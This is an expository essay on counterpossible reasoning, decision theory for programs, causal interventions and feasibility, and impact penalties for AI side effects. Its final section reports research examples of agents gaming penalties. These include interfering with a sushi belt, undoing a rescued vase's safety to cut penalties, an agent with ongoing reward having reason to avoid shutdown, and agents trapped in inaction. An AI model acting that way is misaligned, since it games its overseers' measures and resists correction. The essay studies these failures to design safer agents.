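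Kment proposes to assess each act assuming that it is compatible with everything the agent cannot affect. We therefore assume that D is false when assessing raising her hand, and that D is true when assessing lowering it. The values are then 0.4 and 0.6, as they should be. The same rule also works for Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws, but it conflicts with the standard causal answer to some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws determine your choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If you are certain that they leave even a tiny chance of your choosing otherwise, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Kment accepts this jump because a small change in your view of determinism makes a large difference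 to what you can assume about the box when assessing each choice.

### When the agent is a known program

An act that conflicts with the past and the laws of nature is still logically possible, because the past or the laws could have been different. But if a program returns 5 on a given input, that is a mathematical fact, and the same program could not have returned 10 on that input. "If it returned 10, it would get $10" is therefore a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "if" clause is logically impossible.

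On the nearest-world account, every counterpossible is trivially true, because there is no possible world where its first part holds. "If it returned 10, it would get $10" is true, but so is "if it returned 10, it would get nothing". Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore overvalues impossible outputs. If the possible prizes are $0, $5 and $10, the formula gives each prize a probability of 1 for any output that the program does not return. Every such output is then worth 0 + 5 + 10 = $15, which is more than any prize the program could win.

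### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that uses only what it can prove about its choices can go wrong, as the five-and-ten problem shows. In this problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets *x*, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets *y*". The agent takes the 5 if it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the 10. Each "if" in the statement is a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false.

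The proofs belong to a formal system of arithmetic strong enough to describe programs and its own proofs. Löb's theorem holds for any such system: if the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. The system therefore cannot prove that all its theorems are true unless it can prove every statement.

Let *P* be "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". Assume the search is long enough to find any proof it needs.

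1. Suppose that *P* is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof in which the 5 pays more than the 10, so it takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true because its "if" clause is false.
4. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it contains a description of the agent's program.
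5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

What the agent has proved is true. Since the agent never takes the 10, the second half of *P* is true, and so is "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 10." The mistake is to use a conditional that is true for this reason to predict what would happen if the agent took the 10.

### Logical graphs and proof search

The main example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory holds the other program's choice fixed. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so each program defects and gets 1. But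 identical programs must make the same choice, so this calculation includes results that are logically impossible, those in which only one program defects. Soares and Fallenstein look for a method that avoids this mistake.

A first attempt represents the situation as a graph with a single node for the output of the shared program and arrows from it to both choices. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both choices "cooperate" and gives a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the method recommends cooperating. A graph could also represent an opponent that copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating would then be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

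Drawing the graph is the difficult part. Whoever draws it has to recognise that two machines run the same program, even if the two versions are in different programming languages. It is also unclear how changing one program's output should affect a second program whose output is correlated with the first's but which never refers to it. To answer this, one must already know which logical facts depend on which others. The graph for the two bills is simple, and setting the output to 10 gives $10, but this is because whoever draws the graph assumes that the bills keep their values.

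Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt does not need a graph. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each one, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, there is no proof that either action gives a payoff of 3, but there is a proof that cooperating gives 2, so the agent cooperates.

This method can fail when one program uses it to assess another. Suppose a program always chooses Low, and that High, Medium and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program does not choose Medium. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one can also prove that if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3. A search that checks Medium before High therefore returns Medium as the best action.

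The method works better when a program uses it to make its own choice. If the system could prove that the program does not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The program would then take that action, contradicting the proof that it does not, or take another action for which it had proved the same outcome. So either the program gets the best outcome, or there are no misleading proofs of this sort. In the five-and-ten problem, the program starts with the outcome "$10", proves that taking the 10 leads to it, and stops before it considers any proof about getting $5.

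Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no real computer could run the method in general, because the method has to determine whether a proof exists. It also needs a proof that some action leads to a definite outcome, which it may not have if the outcome depends on chance. To handle chance, the agent would need expected utilities conditional on each output. For any output that it does not return, that means conditioning on an event with probability zero.

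### Functional decision theory

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, which applies the idea of the shared node to decisions in general. An agent should ask what would happen if its decision algorithm, the procedure by which it chooses, had a certain output. In the version that Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives, the value of an act *a* is

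Σ P(*s* ‖ the algorithm selects *a*) · V(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over all states *s*, V(*a*, *s*) is the value of doing *a* in *s*, and "‖" means "on the counterfactual supposition that".

In Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's algorithm explains both the choice and the prediction. If the output had been "take one box", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and filled the opaque box, so functional decision theory recommends taking one box. It agrees with causal decision theory about the smoker whose gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, because the algorithm's output would make no difference to the gene. If both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the extra $1,000. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving it, because an agent whose algorithm output "take both boxes"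 would probably have found the million missing.

For the two bills, functional decision theory recommends taking the $10 bill if an output of 10 would have led to $10. But it needs a theory of counterpossibles to show that this output would have led to $10, and its proponents admit that they do not have a satisfactory one.

Kocurek argues that most agents can manage without a theory of what would follow from a logical impossibility. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function that an agent actually uses, or whichever function the agent uses in the situation being imagined. On the first reading, "if my algorithm had selected the 10" supposes something impossible, because a function could not have had a different output. On the second, it is an ordinary counterfactual in which the agent uses a different function. The second reading works for people, who rarely know what function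 describes their decisions. The first matters for an agent that is certain which function it uses and would remain certain even when supposing a different output. A program with access to its own code may be such an agent.

For these agents, Kocurek suggests treating a counterpossible as a change in what words mean. This also addresses the worry that supposing a contradiction, "*A* and not *A*", gives both *A* and "not *A*" a probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's word "not" from the theorist's, so the agent can suppose a contradiction in its own terms by reinterpreting them, while its probabilities obey the usual rules as the theorist states them.

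To evaluate "if the program returned 10, it would get $10", the agent considers reinterpretations of the sentence's terms that make the first part true, and checks whether the second part is true under them too. It gets the right answer if it reinterprets "the program" as a similar program that returns 10 and changes nothing about the bills. But it could also change what it means by "gets $10". Kocurek holds that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, and admits that this leaves part of the problem unsolved. The method explains how a counterpossible can be false, but someone still has to decide that the value of the bills should stay the same.

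### Options that are possible for all the agent knows

Another approach requires only that an option be possible for all the agent knows. Barbara and Ian could treat both bets as open even though the past had already determined which one each would take. Similarly, a program can know its own code and the laws of logic without having worked out what it will return. Until it works that out, it can give both outputs a probability above zero and expect $10 if it returns 10. This approach needs no impossible worlds, but it does need a theory of probability for agents who have not worked out all the consequences of what they know. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of this kind existed.

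Conditional probabilities can mislead such an agent, as they misled the walker. The agent also loses an option as soon as it proves that it will not take that option, and it may well find such a proof if it searches for proofs about its own choices.

A programmer can prevent this by adding a rule that makes the agent take an action immediately if it proves that it will not take that action. If the system could prove that the agent does not take the 10, the agent would take it, and the system could prove that too, contradicting itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that the agent does not take the 10. The rule also blocks the five-and-ten argument at step 2, because the system cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot rule out that the rule will apply.

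The agent then keeps both options, but only because it cannot work out its own choice. An observer who assumes the system is consistent may still be able to prove which bill the agent takes. For the observer, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had taken the other bill remains a counterpossible.

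## Causal models and interventions that nobody could carry out

We have to decide what stays the same when we suppose that someone had acted differently. Scientists who study causes often settle this in advance by building a structural causal model. Each variable the model explains has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model.

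Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, give a small example about an operator who watches over a process that can go wrong. It has two equations:

1. The operator aborts the process if an alarm shows and there is enough time to respond.
2. A bad outcome occurs if the operator does not abort.

Suppose the alarm shows but there is too little time to respond. The operator does not abort, and the bad outcome occurs. To find out what would have happened if the operator had aborted, we replace the first equation with "the operator aborts" and solve again. In the new solution, the bad outcome does not occur, although there is still too little time to respond.

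Such a replacement is called an intervention. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, writes it as do(*X* = *x*) and describes it as setting one variable while leaving all other relationships unaltered. It resembles Lewis's small miracle, but what it preserves depends on the equations rather than on a measure of similarity between worlds, so the main difficulty is getting the equations right.

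An intervention differs from an observation in what we can infer from it. If we saw the operator abort, we could infer that there had been enough time. Setting "the operator aborts" by intervention removes the equation that connects aborting to the time available, so we can infer nothing about the time. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these "seeing" and "doing". They add "imagining", which is asking what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. A driver who wonders whether braking hard prevented an accident is imagining in this sense, as is someone who asks what would have happened if the operator had aborted.

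The equations in a causal model contain no information about who could carry out an intervention, so we calculate its result in the same way whether it is easy or impossible to perform.

### Whether obesity shortens life

Epidemiologists disagree about whether a causal model's estimate of the effect of a change means anything when no act could produce that change. Their main example is obesity. Nobody can make a person lighter without changing something else. People lose weight through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, each of which also affects survival in other ways. Even if being 10 kilograms lighter would by itself add one year to someone's life, the total effect on their lifespan would depend on how they lost the weight.

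| How the person loses 10 kg | Years gained through weight | Years gained or lost in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Exercise | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Surgery | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Illness | 1 | −6 | −5 |

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that studies of obesity and mortality do not specify which interventions on body mass index (weight relative to height) they compare. The table lists four answers to the question "How long would this person live if they weighed 10 kilograms less?" If a study only compares heavier people with lighter ones, we cannot tell which of the four it estimates.

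They conclude that these studies violate a condition called consistency. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) defines it as the requirement that a treated person's outcome be the one she would have had if she had received that treatment. Aspirin seems to meet this condition trivially, since someone who takes aspirin and dies would have died if she had taken aspirin. But if the "treatment" is a certain weight, we learn little from a person who reached that weight through illness about what would happen to someone who reached it through exercise.

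The statistician Paul Holland took a stricter view in 1986. Dong explains in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that Holland distinguished treatments, such as drugs and diets, from attributes, such as obesity and race, and held that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. Dong objects that this rules out too much, because scientists routinely study the effects of attributes such as mass and chemical composition. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* raises a similar objection to Hernán and Taubman's argument. If obesity cannot be a cause, neither can high blood pressure, high cholesterol or a gene that raises the risk of cancer, and epidemiologists could study only interventions.

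Defenders of the requirement answer that an intervention has to be well defined but does not have to be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), replying to a letter that makes this point, ask what makes an intervention well defined. VanderWeele (2018) suggests that it is well defined if the change, together with the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, entails an outcome or the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The intervention is ambiguous when we have not specified enough about the rest of the universe. For example, if the temperature in a town had been different, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in nearby towns might also have had to be different.

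In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that we should hold all those things fixed and change only the temperature. This disagreement is much like the one about determinism. VanderWeele's example adjusts the surroundings so that the change fits the laws of nature, while Pearl lets the usual connection fail at one point.

Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop structural causal models, takes the same approach to obesity. He imagines that "Lady Nature" directly changes only the amount of fat in someone's body, and that the body responds as it always does. In the table, this adds one year, however people actually lose weight. Hernán and Taubman get four answers because they confuse the supposition that someone weighs less with the means of reducing their weight.

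In Pearl's framework, consistency is a theorem. If someone already weighs 70 kilograms, replacing the equation for her weight with "70 kilograms" changes nothing, so her outcome stays the same. Pearl adds that other sciences manage without specifying how an intervention is carried out. We can raise the pressure in a tyre only by changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it, but we can still ask how the pressure affects the ride. By Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be puzzling that doctors measure it.

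### When even an ideal intervention is ambiguous

Dong largely agrees with Pearl but thinks Pearl underestimates how hard it is to choose variables. Total cholesterol, for example, combines LDL, which contributes to heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. A medium total might consist of medium amounts of both, or of a lot of LDL and little HDL. Asking what would happen if someone's total were medium is therefore ambiguous, even if no way of changing it has side effects. The intervention would have to specify which type to change. Replacing the total with separate variables for LDL and HDL removes the ambiguity.

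Dong argues that Hernán and Taubman do not show that obesity has this problem, since different ways of losing weight could have different results purely because of their side effects. But *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* points out that people can lose weight from the waist, the hips or both, and that current evidence suggests the consequences would differ. This objection is better because it applies to Lady Nature too. Pearl can accept it, since he agrees that body mass index is only a rough measure and thinks that obesity should ideally be a list of factors, which could include where the fat is.

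Nobody can complete this refinement. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* says there is a strong argument that nothing epidemiologists study satisfies consistency in the strictest sense, because some variation always remains. Researchers therefore have to judge which variations matter, much as someone writing a decision table has to judge how finely to describe an act.

Race is harder because people disagree about what it is. Depending on what race is, changing someone's race might mean changing her genes, her upbringing or her ancestors' race, and each change could have different effects. Dong therefore recommends not using race as a cause without first making the concept more precise. Imagining a society in which racial groups differ only in race would remove the ambiguity, but the result might not apply to race as we know it.

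### What we can learn from an impossible intervention

If the variable is precise enough, an intervention that nobody could carry out can still help people choose between those they can. Suppose a treatment affects length of life only through weight. In Pearl's formula, the expected length of life under the treatment is

E(*Y* | do(*I*)) = Σ P(*x* | do(*I*)) · E(*Y* | do(*x*)),

where *Y* is length of life, *I* is the treatment, and the sum runs over the possible weights *x*. The first term on the right is the chance that the treatment produces a certain weight, and the second is the effect of setting that weight directly, which nobody can do. If a drug has a 40% chance of taking off 10 kilograms and otherwise does nothing, it adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 years.

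Researchers who have estimated the effect of weight from a study of one treatment can use that estimate to predict the results of another still in development. If weight had no effect on survival, there would be no point in looking for better ways to prolong life by reducing it. Knowing the effect of weight also helps researchers recognise side effects. In the table, for example, exercise adds three years, and weight accounts for only one of them.

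Pearl gives a similar argument about smoking. No law or educational campaign can end smoking, but if smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude that higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer either. The effect of smoking itself is also more useful to researchers than the effect of an advertising campaign, because it depends less on local culture.

Sometimes the impossible intervention is only a step in a calculation. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and some unmeasured factor influences both smoking and cancer. Nobody can set the amount of tar directly, but researchers can include do(tar) in a derivation that works out the effect of smoking from observations alone. Pearl compares this to using complex numbers to prove a result about ordinary ones.

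Nobody can test a claim about do(tar) by setting the tar, but the same model predicts the effects of interventions that people can carry out. If an experiment that assigned smoking at random gave a different result from the calculation, some assumption in the model would have to be false. A matching result would support the model without proving it.

The laws of physics can provide even better support. Dong borrows an example from the philosopher James Woodward about what would happen to the tides if the Moon were twice as far away. Perhaps no physically possible process could move the Moon without disturbing anything else, but Newtonian mechanics still implies that the Moon's tidal force would be one eighth as strong.

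Medicine rarely has laws like this, so its models depend more on data, which may be missing. *Causal Inference* gives the example of doctors who transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition. Estimating what would have happened to these patients without a transplant requires averaging outcomes over critical patients who did not receive one, and there are none. To rule this out, the textbook requires every treatment being compared to have a probability above zero in each relevant group, a condition called positivity. Jeffrey's theory has the same problem with acts that an agent is certain not to perform. Someone can still write down an equation for critical patients without transplants and calculate an answer, but no data from such patients would support it.

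### The intervention-feasibility gap

The operator could not have aborted in time, so it would be wrong to blame him for the bad outcome, even though the model correctly implies that aborting would have prevented it. Chakraborty and colleagues call this mismatch the "intervention–feasibility gap". It arises when someone assigns responsibility or gives advice based on an intervention that would have changed the outcome but that the agent could not have carried out. In the operator's case, they recommend examining possible reasons he had so little time, such as the speed of the automation, interface delays or the lack of an early warning.

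One solution keeps the causal model's equations and adds a description of what each agent can do. It lists the variables the agent controls directly and gives each action a cost and a "gate", a condition that must hold before the agent can take the action. The gate can depend on what the agent observes, what resources are left and what the rules permit. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if there was a sequence of actions, each with an open gate and a cost within the agent's resources, after which the equations would give a different outcome. If every gate is open and every cost is zero, the agent can make any ordinary intervention on the variables she controls.

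Chakraborty and colleagues apply this to a system that pauses only if enough people approve. Suppose three of five signers must approve, an attack is under way, and nobody has approved a pause. Setting "the system is paused" by intervention would prevent the loss, but no signer controls that variable, only their own approval. No single signer could have prevented the loss, but any three could have done so together while the period for approving a pause was still open, and not even all five could do so after it closed.

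This is a clear improvement for assigning blame, but the result depends on when the assessment starts. If the signers saw the attack and waited until the period had closed, an assessment that starts after that would excuse them all. It has to start earlier to determine whether they are to blame.

The definition also requires only that a successful sequence exist, not that the agent know it. The person at the safe can press any keys, so she "could" have opened it unless the model includes a gate that excludes codes she does not know. Finding a successful sequence can be hard for the modeller too. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether a successful sequence of limited length exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method finds one quickly in every case, although a proposed sequence is quick to check.

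### Advice to a refused borrower

People refused a loan often want to know what they would have to change to get one. Suppose a lender subtracts an applicant's age from her income in thousands and lends if the result is at least 20. An applicant aged 35 who earns 50,000 scores 15. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is either being five years younger or earning 5,000 more.

| Change | Calculation | Decision |
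|---|---|---|
| Five years younger | 50 − 30 = 20 | Accept |
| Earns 5 more now | 55 − 35 = 20 | Accept |
| Earns 5 more in a year | 55 − 36 = 19 | Refuse |
| Earns 6 more in a year | 56 − 36 = 20 | Accept |
| Earns 2 more each year for five years | 60 − 40 = 20 | Accept |

She cannot become younger. She can perhaps earn more, but if this takes a year, she will be 36 and will need 6 more instead of 5. The increase she needs grows by 1 with each further year, so earning 1 more each year would never be enough. Earning 5 more would work only if it happened at once.

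An earlier version of Chakraborty and colleagues' paper, *Feasible Counterfactual Reasoning for Responsibility and Recourse*, describes two responses to this problem in the study of such advice, known as "recourse". One is to separate changes that would reverse a decision from changes a person can make. The other is to look for the smallest intervention in a causal model instead of the smallest change to the applicant's record.

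A causal model matters here because changing one entry in the record may change others. Suppose each year of work experience adds 1 to the applicant's income. If she were five years younger, she would have five fewer years of experience and earn 45, so she would still score 15. Likewise, experience will add 1 of the 6 she needs over the next year, so she has to find only the other 5, perhaps by changing jobs or working longer hours.

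She could also get the loan by reporting a false income, and a test of ability alone would allow this as advice. Chakraborty and colleagues would exclude it because they treat rules and contracts as gates.

We should still consider the impossible change if we want to know whether the lender counts age against her. We set her age to 30 and use a second intervention to hold her income at 50. Her score rises from 15 to 20, so at her present income her age made the difference between acceptance and refusal. Dong calls this a direct effect, as opposed to the total effect, which is zero here because lowering her age would also lower her income. She can't change her age to get the loan, but the direct effect might give her grounds for a complaint.

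## Doing nothing as the comparison in penalties for AI side effects

The harm the cook does by breaking a rotten egg into the bowl depends on which alternative we compare the act with. Designers of AI systems also have to choose a comparison when they try to discourage a system from causing damage that its task does not require.

Many AI agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room, and there is a vase on the shortest path. The robot will walk into the vase unless the designer also penalises broken vases, and nobody can list everything else the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a more general remedy, an impact measure, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for changing its surroundings.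 At each step the agent receives

*r* − β · *d*(*s*, *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* is the distance between them and β is the weight of the penalty. In this field, a "state" is the condition of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, and the agent can change it, unlike a state in Savage's theory. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making an omelet, which requires breaking eggs.

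The baseline is usually the consequence of a course of action that the agent does not take and, in some versions, could not have taken.

### The starting state and the world without the AI

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This state existed, so describing it requires no counterfactual. But comparing the present with it assumes that nothing would have changed if the agent had not acted. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli point out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) that an agent with this baseline can incur a penalty because the hands of a clock have moved.

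The agent can also gain by stopping changes that have nothing to do with it, which researchers call interference. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for interference in which the task reward is set to zero. If the agent can then score better than it would by following the default course of events, it has an incentive to interfere.

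In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) measure impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on, a baseline that allows for changes the AI did not cause. Their agent maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so that no amount of success could make up for an enormous impact.

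To give this world a positive probability, they imagine sending the AI's activation signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the probabilities of various events given that the signal got through with their probabilities given that it did not. Without the gas, the AI would be conditioning on an event of probability zero, as agents in Jeffrey's theory do when they consider acts they are certain not to perform.

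A running AI can't choose the baseline in which it was never switched on. It may be able to switch itself off, but it would already have been on when it made that choice.

That world is also hard to describe. If the gas were most likely to block the signal during an earthquake, the AI would compare its effects with those of an earthquake. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a counterfactual comparison may better measure what the AI causes, but they use conditional probabilities for simplicity. They also note that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again. The world meant to lack the AI might then contain it a few minutes later, unless its designers found a way to make the AI disregard further attempts.

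Another difficulty is that a useful message from the AI makes the world different from one where it is off. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having a stand-in, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector, send a message instead. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector would otherwise do so. In one baseline world in a thousand, the selector picks the stock that goes on to do best. If the AI compares its world only with baseline worlds of that kind, it is not penalized for giving excellent advice, but is still penalized for any other large change.

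They also describe a way for two AIs to achieve something large together. For example, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and the other supplies the vertical one. Each considers only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying the right coordinate has little impact. In fact both are on, so the laser hits. This works only if neither can detect the other. An AI that could see its partner working would have to keep reasoning as if its partner were off, and its behaviour would become hard to predict.

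### Inaction from the start and the rescued vase

Later researchers mostly replaced "never switched on" with a null action, which stands for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assumed in 2018 that taking this action has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. For a system that produces text, the null action could be an empty reply, as Naiff and Goel suggest in *Low-impact agency* (2023). The inaction baseline is then the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the null action at every step since the start.

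Doing nothing is slightly different from never having been turned on. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. For example, people who own a cleaning robot may stop sweeping the floor even if the robot never moves.

Comparing against inaction from the start removes the agent's reason to take the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But it creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks.

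Suppose the agent has ten steps and gets a reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt, which it does at the first step. It loses 0.05 at each step where the vase's fate (whether it will break if the agent does nothing more) differs from its fate in the baseline. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent loses 0.05 at every step where the vase is safe. If it leaves the vase off the belt, it scores 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If it puts the vase back at the second step, it keeps the reward and loses 0.05 only once, so it scores 0.95.

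Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which keeps everything the agent has done so far and replaces only its latest action with the null action. At the first step, the agent is still penalized 0.05 for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken. At the second step, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so leaving it alone carries no penalty, while putting it back adds another 0.05.

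| What the agent does | Score with inaction from the start | Score with inaction from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and leaves it off | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 0.95 | 0.90 |

These scores assume that the agent simulates what would follow each action. If it only checked whether the vase was broken at that moment, it would score 1 whether or not it put the vase back. The vase is still whole when the agent puts it back on the belt, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. The same would be true of an agent that dropped a vase from a tall building. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues run two simulations at each step, one starting with the agent's action and the other with the null action. In both, the agent does nothing afterwards.

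The baselines also differ in whether the agent could bring them about.

| Baseline | Comparison | Could the agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were at the start | Only if it can reverse every change since then |
| Never switched on | How things would be if the AI had never come on | Never |
| Inaction from the start | How things would be if it had always taken the null action | Only before its first other action |
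| Inaction from the previous step | How things would be if it had taken the null action just now | Yes, just before each action |

The last two rows assume that there is a null action. Naiff and Goel describe the difference between these rows as counterfactual versus causal reasoning. An agent that has already acted has to imagine a different past to work out what would have happened if it had never acted, while an agent about to act only has to predict what will follow if it doesn't.

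A designer who prefers to compare against inaction from the start can try to prevent offsetting by changing the reward. One proposal, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to Krakovna and colleagues, is to reward the agent in every state where the task remains complete. If the agent earned 0.1 for each step on which the vase was safe, it would score 10 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.5 by leaving the vase off the belt and only 0.05 by putting it back at the second step.

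Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough that the agent ignores other damage from keeping the task complete. Second, many tasks have no point of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being shut down. In the example, it would lose 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 in reward if it were shut down after the fourth step.

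### The open door

An agent should sometimes undo its own work. In a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Suppose the agent gains 1 for reaching the shop, loses 0.05 for the time spent closing the door, and receives a penalty of 0.3 if the vase breaks.

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the penalty compares the outcome with a house where the door stayed shut and the vase is whole. The agent scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for leaving the door open and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for closing it, so it closes the door.

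With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.3 when it opens the door because, in the simulation, the vase breaks if the agent then does nothing. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The agent scores 0.7 if it leaves the door open and 0.65 if it closes it. If the penalty also applies to changes for the better, closing the door adds another 0.3 to the penalty and lowers the score to 0.35. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended measuring inaction from the start.

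Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two examples by how the change relates to the task. The open door is only a means of reaching the shop, so the agent should close it. The vase's survival is a consequence of completing the task, and probably the reason someone set the task, so the agent should leave the vase intact. Neither baseline makes this distinction, but Lindner and colleagues suggest that a causal model could. The agent could then undo any change except those that the model identifies as effects of reaching the goal. Someone would have to supply the model, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a definite goal.

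Naiff and Goel consider a compromise where the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for the same period. A plan that includes opening and closing the door then scores better than one that leaves it open. The agent can still gain by rescuing a vase and putting it back within the same period, and it ignores any damage afterwards. But Naiff and Goel think undoing recent changes is usually less harmful than undoing old ones, which people may have come to rely on.

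### Why a penalty alone leads to inaction

Under either inaction baseline, an agent that always takes the null action is never penalized. This removes the incentive to interfere, and it also leaves the task reward as the agent's only reason to do anything.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that training can fail in this way. They trained language models on tasks such as system administration and penalized specific forbidden actions, such as destructive commands. Their penalty does not use a baseline, but an agent that does nothing avoids it too. When they trained agents on the penalty with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap".

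Combining the penalty with a reward for success avoided this problem. On a benchmark in which the agent types commands into a real computer system, agents trained with both committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for agents trained only on success. They also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4, so they did not reduce violations by doing less. Both groups rarely completed the tasks, so the result is better evidence about avoiding harm than about getting work done.

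A task reward may not be enough if small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the apricots in it sway the vote that decides a close election. Lindner and colleagues argue that if an agent can predict such effects in detail, almost any action will look very different from doing nothing. The agent then does nothing if β is high, and if β is low enough to let it act, it may also cause real damage.

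They suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had done, instead of single courses of events. If each candidate has about an even chance of winning whatever the voter eats, the breakfast has almost no impact. Hájek gives a similar reason for judging acts by the chances of their consequences. But comparing probabilities helps less if the AI can foresee how the voter will react to apricots.

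### When doing nothing means a crash

An agent that never acts is harmless only if the null action is harmless. A cleaning robot can safely stop where it is, but a car approaching a bend at speed will leave the road if the agent driving it does nothing.

Suppose getting round the bend is worth 1, the distance between an intact car and a wrecked one is 5, and β is 0.3. The stepwise baseline penalises steering round the bend because it prevents the crash that doing nothing would have caused, so steering scores 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing and the car crashes.

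A designer can avoid this result by penalising only changes for the worse, so that steering scores 1. But as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018, the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. Almost any careless driving would go unpenalised too, because the crash is worse.

Simulating what follows an action can cause a different problem if the simulation has the agent do nothing afterwards. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent considering a jump takes off in the simulation but cannot prepare to land. Similarly, a car that steers for a moment and then does nothing still crashes, so the simulation may show little difference between steering and not steering. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. This correctly predicts that steering gets the car round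 the bend, but if the comparison is still with doing nothing, the agent again incurs a penalty for avoiding a crash.

Suppose an agent is driving a car. Comparing its actions with doing nothing from the start works if the car was parked when the agent took over, since it would have stayed parked. The comparison fails if the agent took over from a human driver on a motorway.

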